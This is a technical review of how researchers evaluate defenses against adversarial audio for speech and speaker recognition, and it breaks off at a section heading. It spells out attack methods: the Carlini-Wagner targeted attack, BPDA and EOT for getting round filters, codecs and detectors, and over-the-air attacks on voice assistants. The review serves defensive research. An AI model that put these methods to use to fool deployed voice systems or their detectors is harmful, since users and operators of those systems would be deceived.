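# Evaluation flaws in defenses against audio adversarial examples

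## Adversarial audio, adaptive attacks and the record from image classifiers

An audio adversarial example is a recording that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The model may be a speech recognizer, which turns a recording into text, or a system that identifies speakers or classifies sounds. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular output, such as a voice command that nobody spoke, while in an untargeted attack any wrong output is enough. Adversarial examples for image classifiers came earlier and have a much larger literature. Researchers have proposed many defenses against them, including filters that clean the input, detectors that reject suspicious inputs, and training methods that make the model harder to fool.

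Such a defense is difficult to test because robustness depends on the worst input an attacker could find, which nobody can usually compute exactly. Ordinary accuracy is an average, so a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it. To estimate robustness, researchers run the strongest attack they have and report how often the model survives it, and a weak attack makes that figure too high. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Speech defenses borrowed many of their ideas from image defenses, so those failures matter for speech too.

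### From waveform to transcript

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an attack on Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recognizer, and how the recognizer processes speech. At 16,000 samples per second, a three-second recording is a list of 48,000 whole numbers. A preprocessing step, the mel-frequency cepstrum, splits the recording into 50 frames per second and converts each into a compact description of how its energy spreads over the frequencies. A recurrent neural network then reads the 150 frames in order, carrying a memory from each frame to the next. For every frame it outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a "blank" that stands for no character.

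The recognizer must then turn 150 rows of probabilities into one sentence. Because speakers hold some sounds for several frames, it merges adjacent repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. The sequence "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb"; without the blanks, the two b's would have merged. Many sequences of frame symbols reduce to the same phrase, and each is an alignment of the phrase with the audio.

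The developers train the network on the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is the negative logarithm of a phrase's probability. The probability of the phrase is the sum of the probabilities of every alignment that shrinks to it, and the probability of each alignment is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, frame by frame. For example, if there are only two frames and the phrase is "a", the alignments are "a, a", "a, blank" and "blank, a". If "a" has probability 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and the blank has the rest, the three alignments have probabilities 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. The phrase then has probability 0.8 and a loss of about 0.22. A real sentence has far too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming finds the sum without listing them. Training with this loss doesn't require anyone to mark when the speaker uttered each letter.

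A greedy decoder produces a transcript by taking the most likely symbol in each frame and applying the merging rule. A beam-search decoder follows several candidate alignments at once and picks the phrase with the highest total probability among them, which is usually closer to the best transcript.

### The attack of 2018

Every step from the samples to the loss is differentiable. Training uses this to change the network's weights until the true transcript has a low loss. Carlini and Wagner left the weights alone and changed the recording until a false transcript had a low loss:

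minimize ‖d‖² + c · loss(x + d, t)

Here x is the original recording and d is the perturbation, a list of numbers as long as x that the attacker adds to it. The target t is the phrase the attacker wants as the transcript, and the loss is the CTC loss of that phrase. The term ‖d‖², the sum of the squared changes, keeps the perturbation small. The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to this term, so a larger c allows more noise in order to get closer to the target phrase.

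The attack limits the perturbation's relative loudness, which is its peak level minus the peak level of the speech, in decibels. A more negative value means a quieter perturbation. The attack uses a limit because minimizing the peak directly made the optimization oscillate. The attacker starts with a high limit, finds a solution, lowers the limit and resumes the optimization, and repeats this until no solution is found. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the model and its gradients.

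Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice dataset, gave each ten random false targets, and counted a success only when the transcript matched the target exactly. Every attack succeeded, at a mean relative loudness of −31 dB, meaning the perturbation's peak was about 3% of the speech's peak. A refined version reached −38 dB by fixing one alignment in advance and no longer optimizing characters that already had the highest score in their frame, but its examples were guaranteed to work only against a greedy decoder. A single-step gradient attack produced no targeted examples, because the feature extraction and recurrent layers make the loss too nonlinear for one step.

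These examples were also brittle. A little random noise, too weak to disturb the transcript of ordinary speech, destroyed the false transcript. The same paper showed that attackers could make the examples more robust by using louder perturbations, which weakens the obvious defense of slightly disturbing every input. Examples optimized against many random draws of noise survived noise at −30 dB, with a perturbation about 10 dB louder. Examples optimized with MP3 compression included in the optimization survived MP3 compression, with a perturbation about 15 dB louder. Much of the later dispute over audio defenses is about this tradeoff between robustness and loudness.

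The 2018 examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, but later ones have worked over the air. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) cites an attack that hid commands in music and succeeded over the air with 98% of its target commands against devices such as Google Home and Amazon Alexa. In an indoor test described in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), experimenters played 100 utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate, the number of word edits needed to correct the transcript divided by its length, was 7.45% for clean playback and 78.23% for adversarial playback. The test covered only one indoor setting at one volume, but it shows that over-the-air playback is not a defense in itself.

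### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Suppose a defender adds MP3 compression in front of a recognizer and tests it on the original −31 dB examples. Compression would probably stop most of them. This test uses a fixed attack, one designed without regard to the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defense is completely specified, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. A threat model is the defender's statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do, including the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

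Only an adaptive attack can test a claim of security, because the claim is that no attacker within the threat model succeeds. A fixed attack represents one attacker who doesn't know about the defense, and attackers rarely stay unaware for long. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the adversary knows the algorithm. The defender should keep secret only something that is easy to replace and that the adversary cannot extract, such as fresh randomness for each input. They see no justification for studying an attacker unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some failed even there. They later regretted not making that purpose explicit, and they discourage others from citing the work in support of the weak threat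 model.

Defenses are still sometimes tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them, which is a weak test. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), noise reduction cut the success rate of an attack on a language model with audio input to 0% when an iPhone had re-recorded the adversarial sound, although the original file still worked 70% of the time. The paper warns that an attacker who knew about the countermeasure could design an attack to evade it.

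One successful adaptive attack is enough to show that a defense is weak. A failed one is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attempt was good, so judging the defense then requires examining the quality of the attack.

### Obfuscated gradients and how attackers get around them

Strong white-box attacks follow gradients. The standard one for images, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that raise the model's loss and brings the result back within the perturbation budget after each step. If a defense makes the gradient useless, PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this gradient obfuscation and describe three ways it arises, along with a way for attackers to get around each.

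**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some part of the defense is not differentiable, as with rounding or file compression, or is numerically unstable. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forward and substitutes a smooth function for it only when computing gradients. In the simplest case a preprocessor g cleans the input before the classifier f sees it. Since g is meant to return nearly the same input, g(x) ≈ x, the attacker treats its derivative as that of the identity function. This is the straight-through form:

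∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attack cleans the current input, takes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more of them, but the errors largely average out. The MP3 attack on DeepSpeech worked this way. Using the substitute for the cleaning step on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless in the cases Athalye and colleagues tried.

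**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that use fresh randomness on every input, for example by resizing an image at random. A gradient from one random draw points in a direction that may not help on the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over draws r₁, …, rₙ of the randomness:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

The attacker looks for an input that fools the model on average over the defense's random choices. Against a defense that drops neurons at random, ten random draws per step gave useful gradients.

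Vanishing or exploding gradients appear when a defense runs a long loop, such as repeated passes through a generative model, because backpropagating through the loop is like backpropagating through an extremely deep network. The attacker can avoid this with a change of variable, x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then optimizes over z without differentiating through the loop.

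*Keep It Real* (2025), which tests image-compression models as defenses, shows how much the measured robustness of the same defense can vary with the attack. One of the models, Hyperprior, had a standard accuracy of 78.7%. White-box PGD left accuracy at 78.8%, which made the defense look perfect. A black-box attack, which does not use the defended model's gradients, reduced accuracy to 48.8%, straight-through BPDA to 10.9%, and BPDA with a neural network as the substitute to 1.0%. Compression models that produce more realistic images lost only a little accuracy to the same adaptive attacks, so compression defenses do not always fail.

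### The image record

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, each under the defense's own stated threat model. The table shows the drop in accuracy for four cases. Its rows use different datasets and perturbation budgets, so only comparisons within a row are valid.

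| Defense | Source of the obfuscation | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns pixel values into discrete codes | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from clean patches | Non-differentiable, in part random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Fresh randomness per input | 32.8% | 0% |
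| PixelDefend, purification with a generative model | Long chain of network evaluations | 46% | 9% |

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing, had dismissed an attack over more of the randomness as "computationally impossible". EOT carried out such an attack. The two defenses whose claims held both relied on adversarial training, in which the model is trained to classify adversarial examples correctly. The better of the two reached only 47% accuracy under attack.

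After this, defenders began to test adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defense papers that tested adaptively rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defenses from the main machine-learning conferences, including a detector for audio, and circumvented all of them. This result is more uncomfortable than the one from 2018 because they needed no new techniques, and the defenders had known they should attack their own systems but had done it badly.

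One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense. Another was to use a loss function whose maximum did not correspond to a successful attack, so that even a perfect optimizer would have failed. One detector rejected images if random noise changed the classifier's prediction, or if it took too many gradient steps to turn them into adversarial examples. Its proponents had attacked it with a sum of four loss terms and a PGD implementation that omitted a standard gradient normalization. Tramèr and colleagues built a confident adversarial example with ordinary PGD, then searched along the line back to the original image for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset fell to 0%, and the detector flagged nothing. Another classifier's accuracy fell only from 55% to 37%, and Tramèr and colleagues argued from its simplicity and further checks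 that much lower figures were unlikely.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-tested a defense that combines several noisy resolutions of an image with predictions from several network layers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% under AutoAttack, a standard automated suite, to 11% under an attack that used EOT and replaced one obstructive component with a plain average. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's proposers, found a bug in the first version of their report that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial examples to disk and checking them with a separate script that contains only the original defense.

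Adversarial training remains the main empirical defense that has held up, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and does not carry over from one kind of perturbation to another.

### Warning signs and guidelines

Several of these failures were visible in the defenders' own results. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

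- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not reach 100% success. Such an attacker could replace the input with a different one altogether, so the fault must lie in the search.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate, although every small perturbation is also available to an attacker with a large budget.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, or a single gradient step beats many. In both cases the stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one. The thermometer defense showed this in its own paper: examples made on another model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.
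- Random sampling inside the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient descent missed.
- The adaptive attack does no better than a fixed one. It has all the same information and more, so a tie suggests that the adaptation did not work.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues add steps that take little effort. They recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack improves, and freezing the randomness of a randomized defense to confirm that the attack then succeeds. They also recommend taking the best attack for each input separately, since averages over the dataset can hide inputs on which a weak attack succeeded. They ask for a precise threat model and for released code and trained models, and they warn against treating the checklist as a certificate, because a worthless defense could satisfy every item.

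Few followed the advice, and Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, blame the difficulty of applying it by hand. They turned it into six automatic checks. One detects attacks that found an adversarial example but returned a later point that was not adversarial, a bug they located in the four most used attack libraries. Another detects attacks that were not adapted to the defense, by checking whether an example fools a stand-in model without the defense but not the defended model. In a test of JPEG compression, the original attack had left the compression out. With BPDA and a better loss, accuracy fell from 74% to about 1%. Passing all six checks rules out only known faults.

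Another approach is the unit test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), which modifies a defended classifier so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, then runs the evaluator's attack on it. An attack that misses some of these examples is too weak to support a claim that the real defense is robust. The attack in the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere found only 60% of them.

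In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an ensemble of AI agents broke 37% of real published image defenses and 87% of simplified exercise versions. The 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks could not be automated now looks too strong. Those agents could have caught some weak defenses before publication, though an agent's failure to break a defense would prove as little about its robustness as a person's failure.

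### What is different about sound

Carlini and colleagues call audio the domain closest to images, since both are long lists of nearly continuous numbers, and they suggest it as an easy second test for image defenses. Hussain and colleagues object that the failure of image defenses does not show that speech defenses will also fail. A speech recognizer passes audio through feature extraction, a sequence model and a language component, and an attacker has to make the whole system output one exact phrase even after the defense has processed the audio. They also observe that many audio defenses had not been thoroughly tested against adaptive attacks, so it was not yet clear who was right.

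An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a speech recognizer's transcript can be wrong in one letter or in every word. A targeted attack can fail to produce its target phrase and still ruin the transcript. Detectors can also compare whole transcripts, while image detectors have only labels or scores to compare. Does a sequence output make adaptive attacks harder to build, or does it mainly make their success harder to measure?

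The other difference is the limit on perturbation size. Image researchers mostly agreed on a limit per pixel and then argued about accuracy within it. In audio, the limit that matters is whether a person notices the perturbation, and decibels measure that only roughly. The MP3-resistant examples of 2018 needed perturbations about 15 dB louder than the ordinary ones, which raises a typical perturbation from 3% of the speech's peak amplitude to roughly 16%. It is unclear whether a defense has failed if it can be beaten only by an attack that people would hear.

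## Filters, resampling and lossy codecs as defenses

The easiest way to defend a speech model is to alter every recording slightly before the model receives it, because a developer can add a filter or codec without retraining the model. The model can usually still transcribe ordinary speech, since recognizers have to handle telephone audio and compressed files. Researchers have tested such defenses since 2018, and their conclusions have depended mostly on which attack they used.

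### How filtering disrupts a perturbation

Quantization rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of some step q. Digital audio usually stores samples as whole numbers between −32,768 and 32,767, and an adversarial perturbation may change each one by only a few units. If q is 256, samples of 300 and 305 both round to 256, so a change of 5 units disappears. Such a change survives only where it pushes a sample across a rounding boundary, which happens to about 2% of samples if their values are evenly spread.

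Smoothing replaces each sample with the mean or median of its neighbors, which suppresses rapid changes between samples. Downsampling from 16,000 to 8,000 samples per second removes everything above 4,000 Hz, because the lower rate cannot represent higher frequencies. The defender then interpolates back to the original rate. A band-pass filter removes frequencies outside a chosen range, such as 300 to 4,000 Hz. Lossy codecs such as MP3, AAC and Opus save space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to notice. Attackers try to keep their perturbations unnoticeable, so a codec may discard much of them too.

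A fixed attack optimizes against the recognizer alone, so it doesn't favor perturbations that survive filtering, resampling or lossy compression. Many attacks also stop as soon as the output changes, which leaves the recording close to the point where the output would change back. Ordinary speech is usually further from any point where the output changes. But a recognizer with a filter in front can still have adversarial examples of its own.

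### The first tests

Rajaratnam and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, used audio processing to detect attacks. They tried compression, speech codecs, band-pass filtering and panning, and combined them by letting each method vote on whether a recording was adversarial. The system learned how many votes should trigger an alarm. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) reports that this vote did better than more sophisticated combinations, with 93.5% precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and 91.2% recall (the share of adversarial recordings caught).

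Those figures come from the examples of a single attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which evolves a perturbation with a genetic algorithm. The attack needs no gradients, so a non-differentiable codec doesn't prevent it. A tester could have run the same search with the codecs in place and rewarded candidates that drew fewer votes. The precision figure also depends on the share of recordings that are adversarial. If half the test set was adversarial, 93.5% precision implies false alarms on about 6% of genuine recordings. In a service where one recording in a thousand is adversarial, fewer than two alarms in a hundred would then be real.

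*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested transformations against both fixed and adaptive attacks. One of the fixed attacks was the genetic attack on a classifier of one-word commands, which succeeded 84% of the time without a defense. Quantization with a step of 256 cut this to 2.1%, median smoothing to 2.7% and downsampling to 3.2%. Quantization restored the true label for 63.8% of the adversarial recordings and lowered accuracy on clean commands only from 89.2% to 89.0%. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the audio, cut attack success to 8.2%, but Yang and colleagues gave it little credit. With ten possible commands, destroying the recording completely would reduce a targeted attack's success rate to about 10%.

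Transcripts were harder to repair, and a filter could ruin the attacker's sentence without recovering the speaker's. Yang and colleagues ran the 2018 attack of Carlini and Wagner on 50 clips from each of two datasets and measured the word error rate against what the speaker had said. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the recognizer's error was about 3% on clean speech and 103% under attack (extra words can push the rate above 100%). Quantization reduced the error under attack to 29%, median smoothing to 35% and downsampling to 41%. On Common Voice, the error under attack was still around 70% after each of these transformations, compared with 27.5% on clean speech. Quantizing the clean speech raised its error to 42.9%.

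They then rebuilt the attack for each transformation. Downsampling and average smoothing are differentiable, so the attack could follow the gradient straight through them. For median smoothing it passed the gradient to whichever sample was the median. Quantization needed a change to the optimization problem:

minimize ‖q·d‖² + c · loss(x + q·d, t)

The symbols are the same as in the 2018 attack, except that the attacker now adds q·d to the recording instead of d. When d consists of whole numbers, every change is a multiple of q, so rounding preserves it exactly. In the earlier example, adding 256 to the sample 300 gives 556, which rounds to 512. The unaltered sample rounds to 256, so the difference is still 256.

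| Transformation | Fixed genetic attack on one-word commands: success | Rebuilt attack on transcripts: success (LibriSpeech / Common Voice) | Relative loudness of the transcript attack (LibriSpeech / Common Voice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | – | −36.1 / −35.7 dB |
| Quantization, step 256 | 2.1% | 98% / 100% | −11.0 / −9.5 dB |
| Median smoothing | 2.7% | 98% / 96% | −23.6 / −23.4 dB |
| Downsampling to 8,000 Hz | 3.2% | 92% / 90% | −21.4 / −20.9 dB |

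The rebuilt attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, but their perturbations were louder. Smoothing and downsampling raised the perturbation by 10 to 15 dB. Quantization raised it by about 25 dB, taking its peak from under 2% of the speech's peak to around 30%. Yang and colleagues wrote that human ears could ignore the increase, yet they also gave −15 to −45 dB as the tolerable range, and both quantization figures lie outside it. The results show that quantization does not prevent targeted attacks, but without a reported listening test they leave open whether it makes them audible. Yang and colleagues concluded that input transformations have the same weakness as their image counterparts and preferred their own detector, which compares the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole.

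A later test that limited the size of the perturbation was less favorable to the filters. *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared its own defense, which purifies audio with a diffusion model, with average smoothing, median smoothing, downsampling, low-pass filtering and band-pass filtering. The task was spoken digit recognition, and the attacker could change each sample by at most 0.002 on a scale where full amplitude is 1. Clean accuracy was 99% or 100% with every filter. Under an adaptive PGD attack, it fell to between 2% and 6% after 10 steps. After 100 steps it was 1% with all five filters, the same as with no defense, so at this limit the attacker did not need a louder perturbation to defeat them. A black-box attack left accuracy at 16% to 24% with the filters and 21% with no defense.

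### Twenty-two transformations for speaker recognition

The largest study of these defenses, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), tested 22 transformations on systems that identify who is speaking. These systems condense a voice into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare it with the embeddings of enrolled speakers. Four of the transformations operate on the waveform over time, three operate on its frequencies, and seven are lossy codecs. The other eight are variants of a new method, feature compression, which groups similar frames of the extracted features and replaces each group with its average.

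The evaluation used seven attacks, four white-box and three black-box, and counted an attack as successful if the system named any wrong speaker. The main system had ten enrolled speakers and correctly identified the speaker in 99.8% of 1,000 clean test recordings. Most attacks had the same budget, 0.002.

The fixed attacks alone gave contradictory results on the codecs. One of them searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the output, and its confidence setting controls how far past that point it continues. At a confidence of zero, it stops there. The constant-bit-rate codecs in the table use the same number of bits for every second of audio, while the variable-bit-rate codecs use more where the sound is harder to encode.

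| Codec | Bit rate | Accuracy on clean speech | Accuracy under the smallest-perturbation attack, confidence zero | Lowest accuracy under any fixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Constant | 88.6% | 84.0% | 14.1% |
| Speex | Constant | 93.8% | 88.1% | 6.6% |
| AMR | Constant | 96.8% | 94.8% | 5.8% |
| AAC | Constant | 92.7% | 83.6% | 1.6% |
| MP3 | Constant | 96.4% | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| AAC | Variable | 99.8% | 89.7% | 0.0% |
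| MP3 | Variable | 99.6% | 87.4% | 0.0% |

Every codec looks like a good defense in the fourth column and a poor one in the fifth, although neither column includes an attack adapted to the codec. The difference comes mainly from the confidence of the adversarial examples. With constant-bit-rate MP3, accuracy fell from 87.6% at a confidence of zero to 63.9% at 10 and 0.4% at 50. The more confident examples carried more noise, but even at 50 their noise level was close to that of PGD. A test that used only examples near the decision boundary would have made the defense look stronger than it is, even with correct code.

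The adaptive attacks also defeated most of the defenses that had held up against strong fixed attacks. Quantization and added random noise had looked best, with 61% and 78% accuracy under fixed PGD with 10 steps. Chen and colleagues got around quantization with BPDA, using the identity function to approximate its gradient, and around the noise with EOT in the white-box setting. The smoothing methods and filters are differentiable, so attacking them needed no special technique. Randomized transformations did better against black-box attacks, because randomness interfered with the attackers' search.

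Codecs were the exception, and the results depended on whether the bit rate was variable or constant. On variable-bit-rate AAC and MP3, BPDA cut accuracy under the smallest-perturbation attack by 70.1 and 59.8 percentage points, while the ratio of speech to noise fell by at most 4.1 dB. Against the five constant-bit-rate codecs, BPDA attacks with a fixed budget did no better than attacks that ignored the codec. The smallest-perturbation attack, which has no budget, succeeded more often with BPDA, but on constant-bit-rate AAC and MP3 it added 18 to 20 dB more noise than it needed without a defense. Chen and colleagues compare this with the extra loudness that MP3-resistant examples needed in 2018.

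They report that this differs from images, where BPDA with the identity function had broken all seven input transformations that researchers had tried it on. They conclude that some non-differentiable codecs remain effective against current evasion techniques.

### What a failed BPDA attack proves

An attacker who knows about a codec can always use a fixed attack that ignores it, so the defense can't claim higher accuracy than it achieves against that attack. This upper limit is 0% for constant-bit-rate MP3 and 1.6% for AAC. When BPDA does no better than a fixed attack, the most likely cause is a fault in the BPDA attack.

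BPDA only estimates the direction of each step, so it can fail either because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the estimates are too poor. To see which was more likely, Chen and colleagues measured how far each transformation moves the waveform. Quantization and the variable-bit-rate codecs changed the waveform only slightly, so the identity function was a fair substitute for them. The constant-bit-rate codecs changed it much more.

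They also found that the codecs' output no longer lines up with the input in time. This is a serious problem for BPDA, because the identity substitute applies the gradient at each output sample to the same-numbered input sample. Suppose a codec delays a 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond, which is 8 samples at 16,000 samples per second. One cycle of the tone lasts 16 samples, so the delay is half a cycle, and the gradient step pushes that part of the sound in exactly the wrong direction.

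The most direct further test is therefore to use a better substitute for the codec when computing the gradient. Chen and colleagues suggest aligning the two waveforms first or using a more accurate approximation, but leave both for later work. One option is to train a neural network to imitate the codec, since a network is differentiable. In the image-compression experiments of *Keep It Real*, attacks using such a network removed most of the accuracy that remained after attacks using the identity function.

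Gradient-free search gives independent evidence because it needs only the defended system's outputs. The black-box attack FAKEBOB, for example, estimates a direction by querying the system on many noisy copies of a recording. When Chen and colleagues included the codec in those queries, accuracy fell by 53.3 points for constant-bit-rate AAC and by 16.9 points for MP3, even though BPDA had gained nothing there. BPDA did break the variable-bit-rate versions, but the adaptive black-box attacks did worse on them than the fixed ones, probably because changes in bit rate made the system's response too erratic for a reliable estimate. Testing with only one of these methods would therefore have made one version or the other look robust.

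Gradient-free attacks can also fail because of the search method rather than the defense. SirenAttack, which moves a swarm of candidate perturbations through the space of recordings, gained nothing from adapting to average smoothing, downsampling and the two frequency filters at a budget of 0.002, although all four are differentiable and easy to attack with gradients. At a budget of 0.02, the adaptive version reduced accuracy to 0% with smoothing and with downsampling, whereas the non-adaptive version left 42.9% and 53.3%. The smaller budget was too small for this search method, so the result at 0.002 is little evidence of how strong the defenses are.

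Transfer, the third test, uses high-confidence examples made on the undefended model or another substitute. It involves no gradient through the codec, so a poor approximation of that gradient cannot weaken it. The fixed attacks in Chen and colleagues' study are already a test of this kind, and the codecs did badly against them. If transfer works where BPDA fails, the defense has obscured its gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The case for real robustness is much stronger if a good differentiable model of the codec, a well-tuned gradient-free search and high-confidence transfer all fail, and attack success rises steadily as the budget grows, although a better attack could still overturn it. No constant-bit-rate codec in the study met that standard. Opus came closest, but it kept at most 14.1% accuracy.

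The settings of an attack can matter as much as its gradients. Chen and colleagues' best defense combined feature compression with adversarial training. Because the compression starts grouping frames from a random choice, the attack used EOT with 50 random draws per step, and PGD with 100 steps left 85.5% accuracy. They then tuned the attack on 1,000 of the test recordings, with 275 draws per step and a smaller step size, and accuracy settled at 60.6%. Stopping at the first reasonable settings would have overstated the defense by about 25 points. The combination still did better than adversarial training alone, which kept 47.0% under its own tuned attack, and it raised the number of queries per recording from 100 to 27,500.

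Adding a transformation to adversarial training often reduced accuracy under attack. With average smoothing, median smoothing or downsampling, accuracy under the 100-step attack was 43% to 44%, about ten percentage points lower than with adversarial training alone.

### A fixed-attack test in 2025

The older way of testing is still in use. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) studies an attack on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. The attacker places a 0.64-second snippet of noise before a recording, which makes the model produce its end-of-text marker immediately and return an empty transcript. The same snippet works on most recordings, and against the smallest English-only version of the model it worked on every test recording.

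Wong and Shen then tried two defenses. One was mu-law compression, which telephone networks use. It rescales samples logarithmically so that quiet sounds keep more detail when stored in fewer bits. It did not weaken the attack, which is unsurprising if the experiment followed the published formulas. They contain no rounding step, and without rounding, compressing and then decompressing a recording returns it unchanged.

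A low-pass filter with a 6,500 Hz cutoff did better, but 37% of the attacked recordings still gave an empty transcript, and the attack kept about a third of its strength on the four measures that Wong and Shen used. Oddly, a 5,500 Hz filter, which removes more of the signal, left 68.5% of transcripts empty. Wong and Shen ran most of their experiments only once, so some of this difference may be noise.

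They call the filter a potentially effective defense if others configure it well and test it on more attacks. They never trained a snippet with the filter in place. This would have been simple, because a low-pass filter is linear and differentiable and the attack already optimizes its snippet by gradient descent over many recordings. In Wu and colleagues' adaptive test, accuracy with similar filters was about 1%. That test used a different model and a different attack goal from muting Whisper, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests the filter would probably fail against a snippet trained with it in place.

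### FraudWhistler

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FraudWhistler*, accept that adaptive attacks can bypass filters placed in front of a speaker-recognition system. Their system instead detects attacks by making several distorted copies of a recording and checking how much the speaker score changes. Large changes suggest an adversarial example, because genuine speech should give a more stable score. They claim that the detector withstands an attacker who knows how it works.

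The distortions were chosen by attacking each candidate first and measuring how much more the score dropped for adversarial recordings than for genuine ones, on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Under a fixed attack, this gap was 0.43 for smoothing, 0.34 for resampling and 0.18 for filtering. Under an adaptive attack with the same budget, it fell to −0.20, −0.09 and −0.16 respectively. A negative gap means that scores dropped more for genuine recordings than for adversarial ones, so a detector that relied on these distortions would tend to flag genuine speakers. The gap fell from 0.61 to 0.24 for quantization and from 0.64 to 0.23 for a codec, but only from 0.68 to 0.59 for added noise.

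The final system uses quantization, a codec, noise, and artificial reverberation, and it randomly removes short chunks and frequency bands. A classifier trained only on genuine recordings then flags unusual patterns of score changes.

Wang and colleagues report 98.7% accuracy on adversarial examples from fixed attacks. That figure also counts examples that never fooled the speaker system as successes for the detector. The detector flagged 86% to 94% of adversarial recordings, depending on the task, and wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of genuine ones.

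For the adaptive test they minimized a sum of losses:

loss(x + d, t) + Σᵢ cᵢ · loss(gᵢ(x + d), t)

Here t is the speaker the attacker wants to impersonate, the gᵢ are the six distortions, and no sample may change by more than the budget. The system must recognize the perturbed audio as t, both undistorted and under each distortion. The attack used BPDA for quantization and EOT for the four random distortions. Wang and colleagues varied the budget from 0.001 to 0.10, and success rose with it, as it should if the attack works. At about 75% success, the speech was less than 15 dB stronger than the noise. They acknowledge that the detector may be vulnerable at such budgets but argue that people would notice the noise.

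Wang and colleagues asked 31 volunteers to listen to 60 adversarial recordings each and judge whether each was genuine or adversarial. As the attack's budget grew, listeners caught more of the recordings and the detector caught fewer. The two curves crossed at 84%, which is the "worst case" accuracy in the paper's abstract. At larger budgets the detector alone is less accurate, so the figure holds only if a person is listening, and an automated telephone bank may have nobody listening. Wang and colleagues also describe no genuine recordings in the listening test. A volunteer who called everything adversarial would have scored 100%, so the test does not measure how often people would mistake an ordinary noisy recording for an attack.

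The attack could be improved. Its objective rewards stable scores but leaves out the classifier that makes the final decision, so it covers only part of the defended system. It is also unclear how the attack handles the codec. Wang and colleagues list the codec among the distortions that need BPDA when they choose the distortions, but compute its gradient directly in the final attack. The pseudocode in their appendix adds the perturbation after the distortion, while the formula above distorts the perturbed recording. If the code followed the pseudocode, the gradients would not have accounted for how the distortions change the perturbation, and the attack would have been much weaker than it looks.

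FraudWhistler received a more serious test than most of the earlier filters and codecs, with a stated adaptive objective and a range of budgets. However, its 84% was measured with perturbations limited only by their largest sample. One of the fixed attacks in the same study hid its perturbation beneath louder parts of the speech, where it is hard to hear, but Wang and colleagues did not combine this with the adaptive attack. An attacker who did could probably use a larger budget before listeners noticed, which would move the crossing point below 84%.

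## The temporal-dependency detector and the adaptive test that missed its weakness

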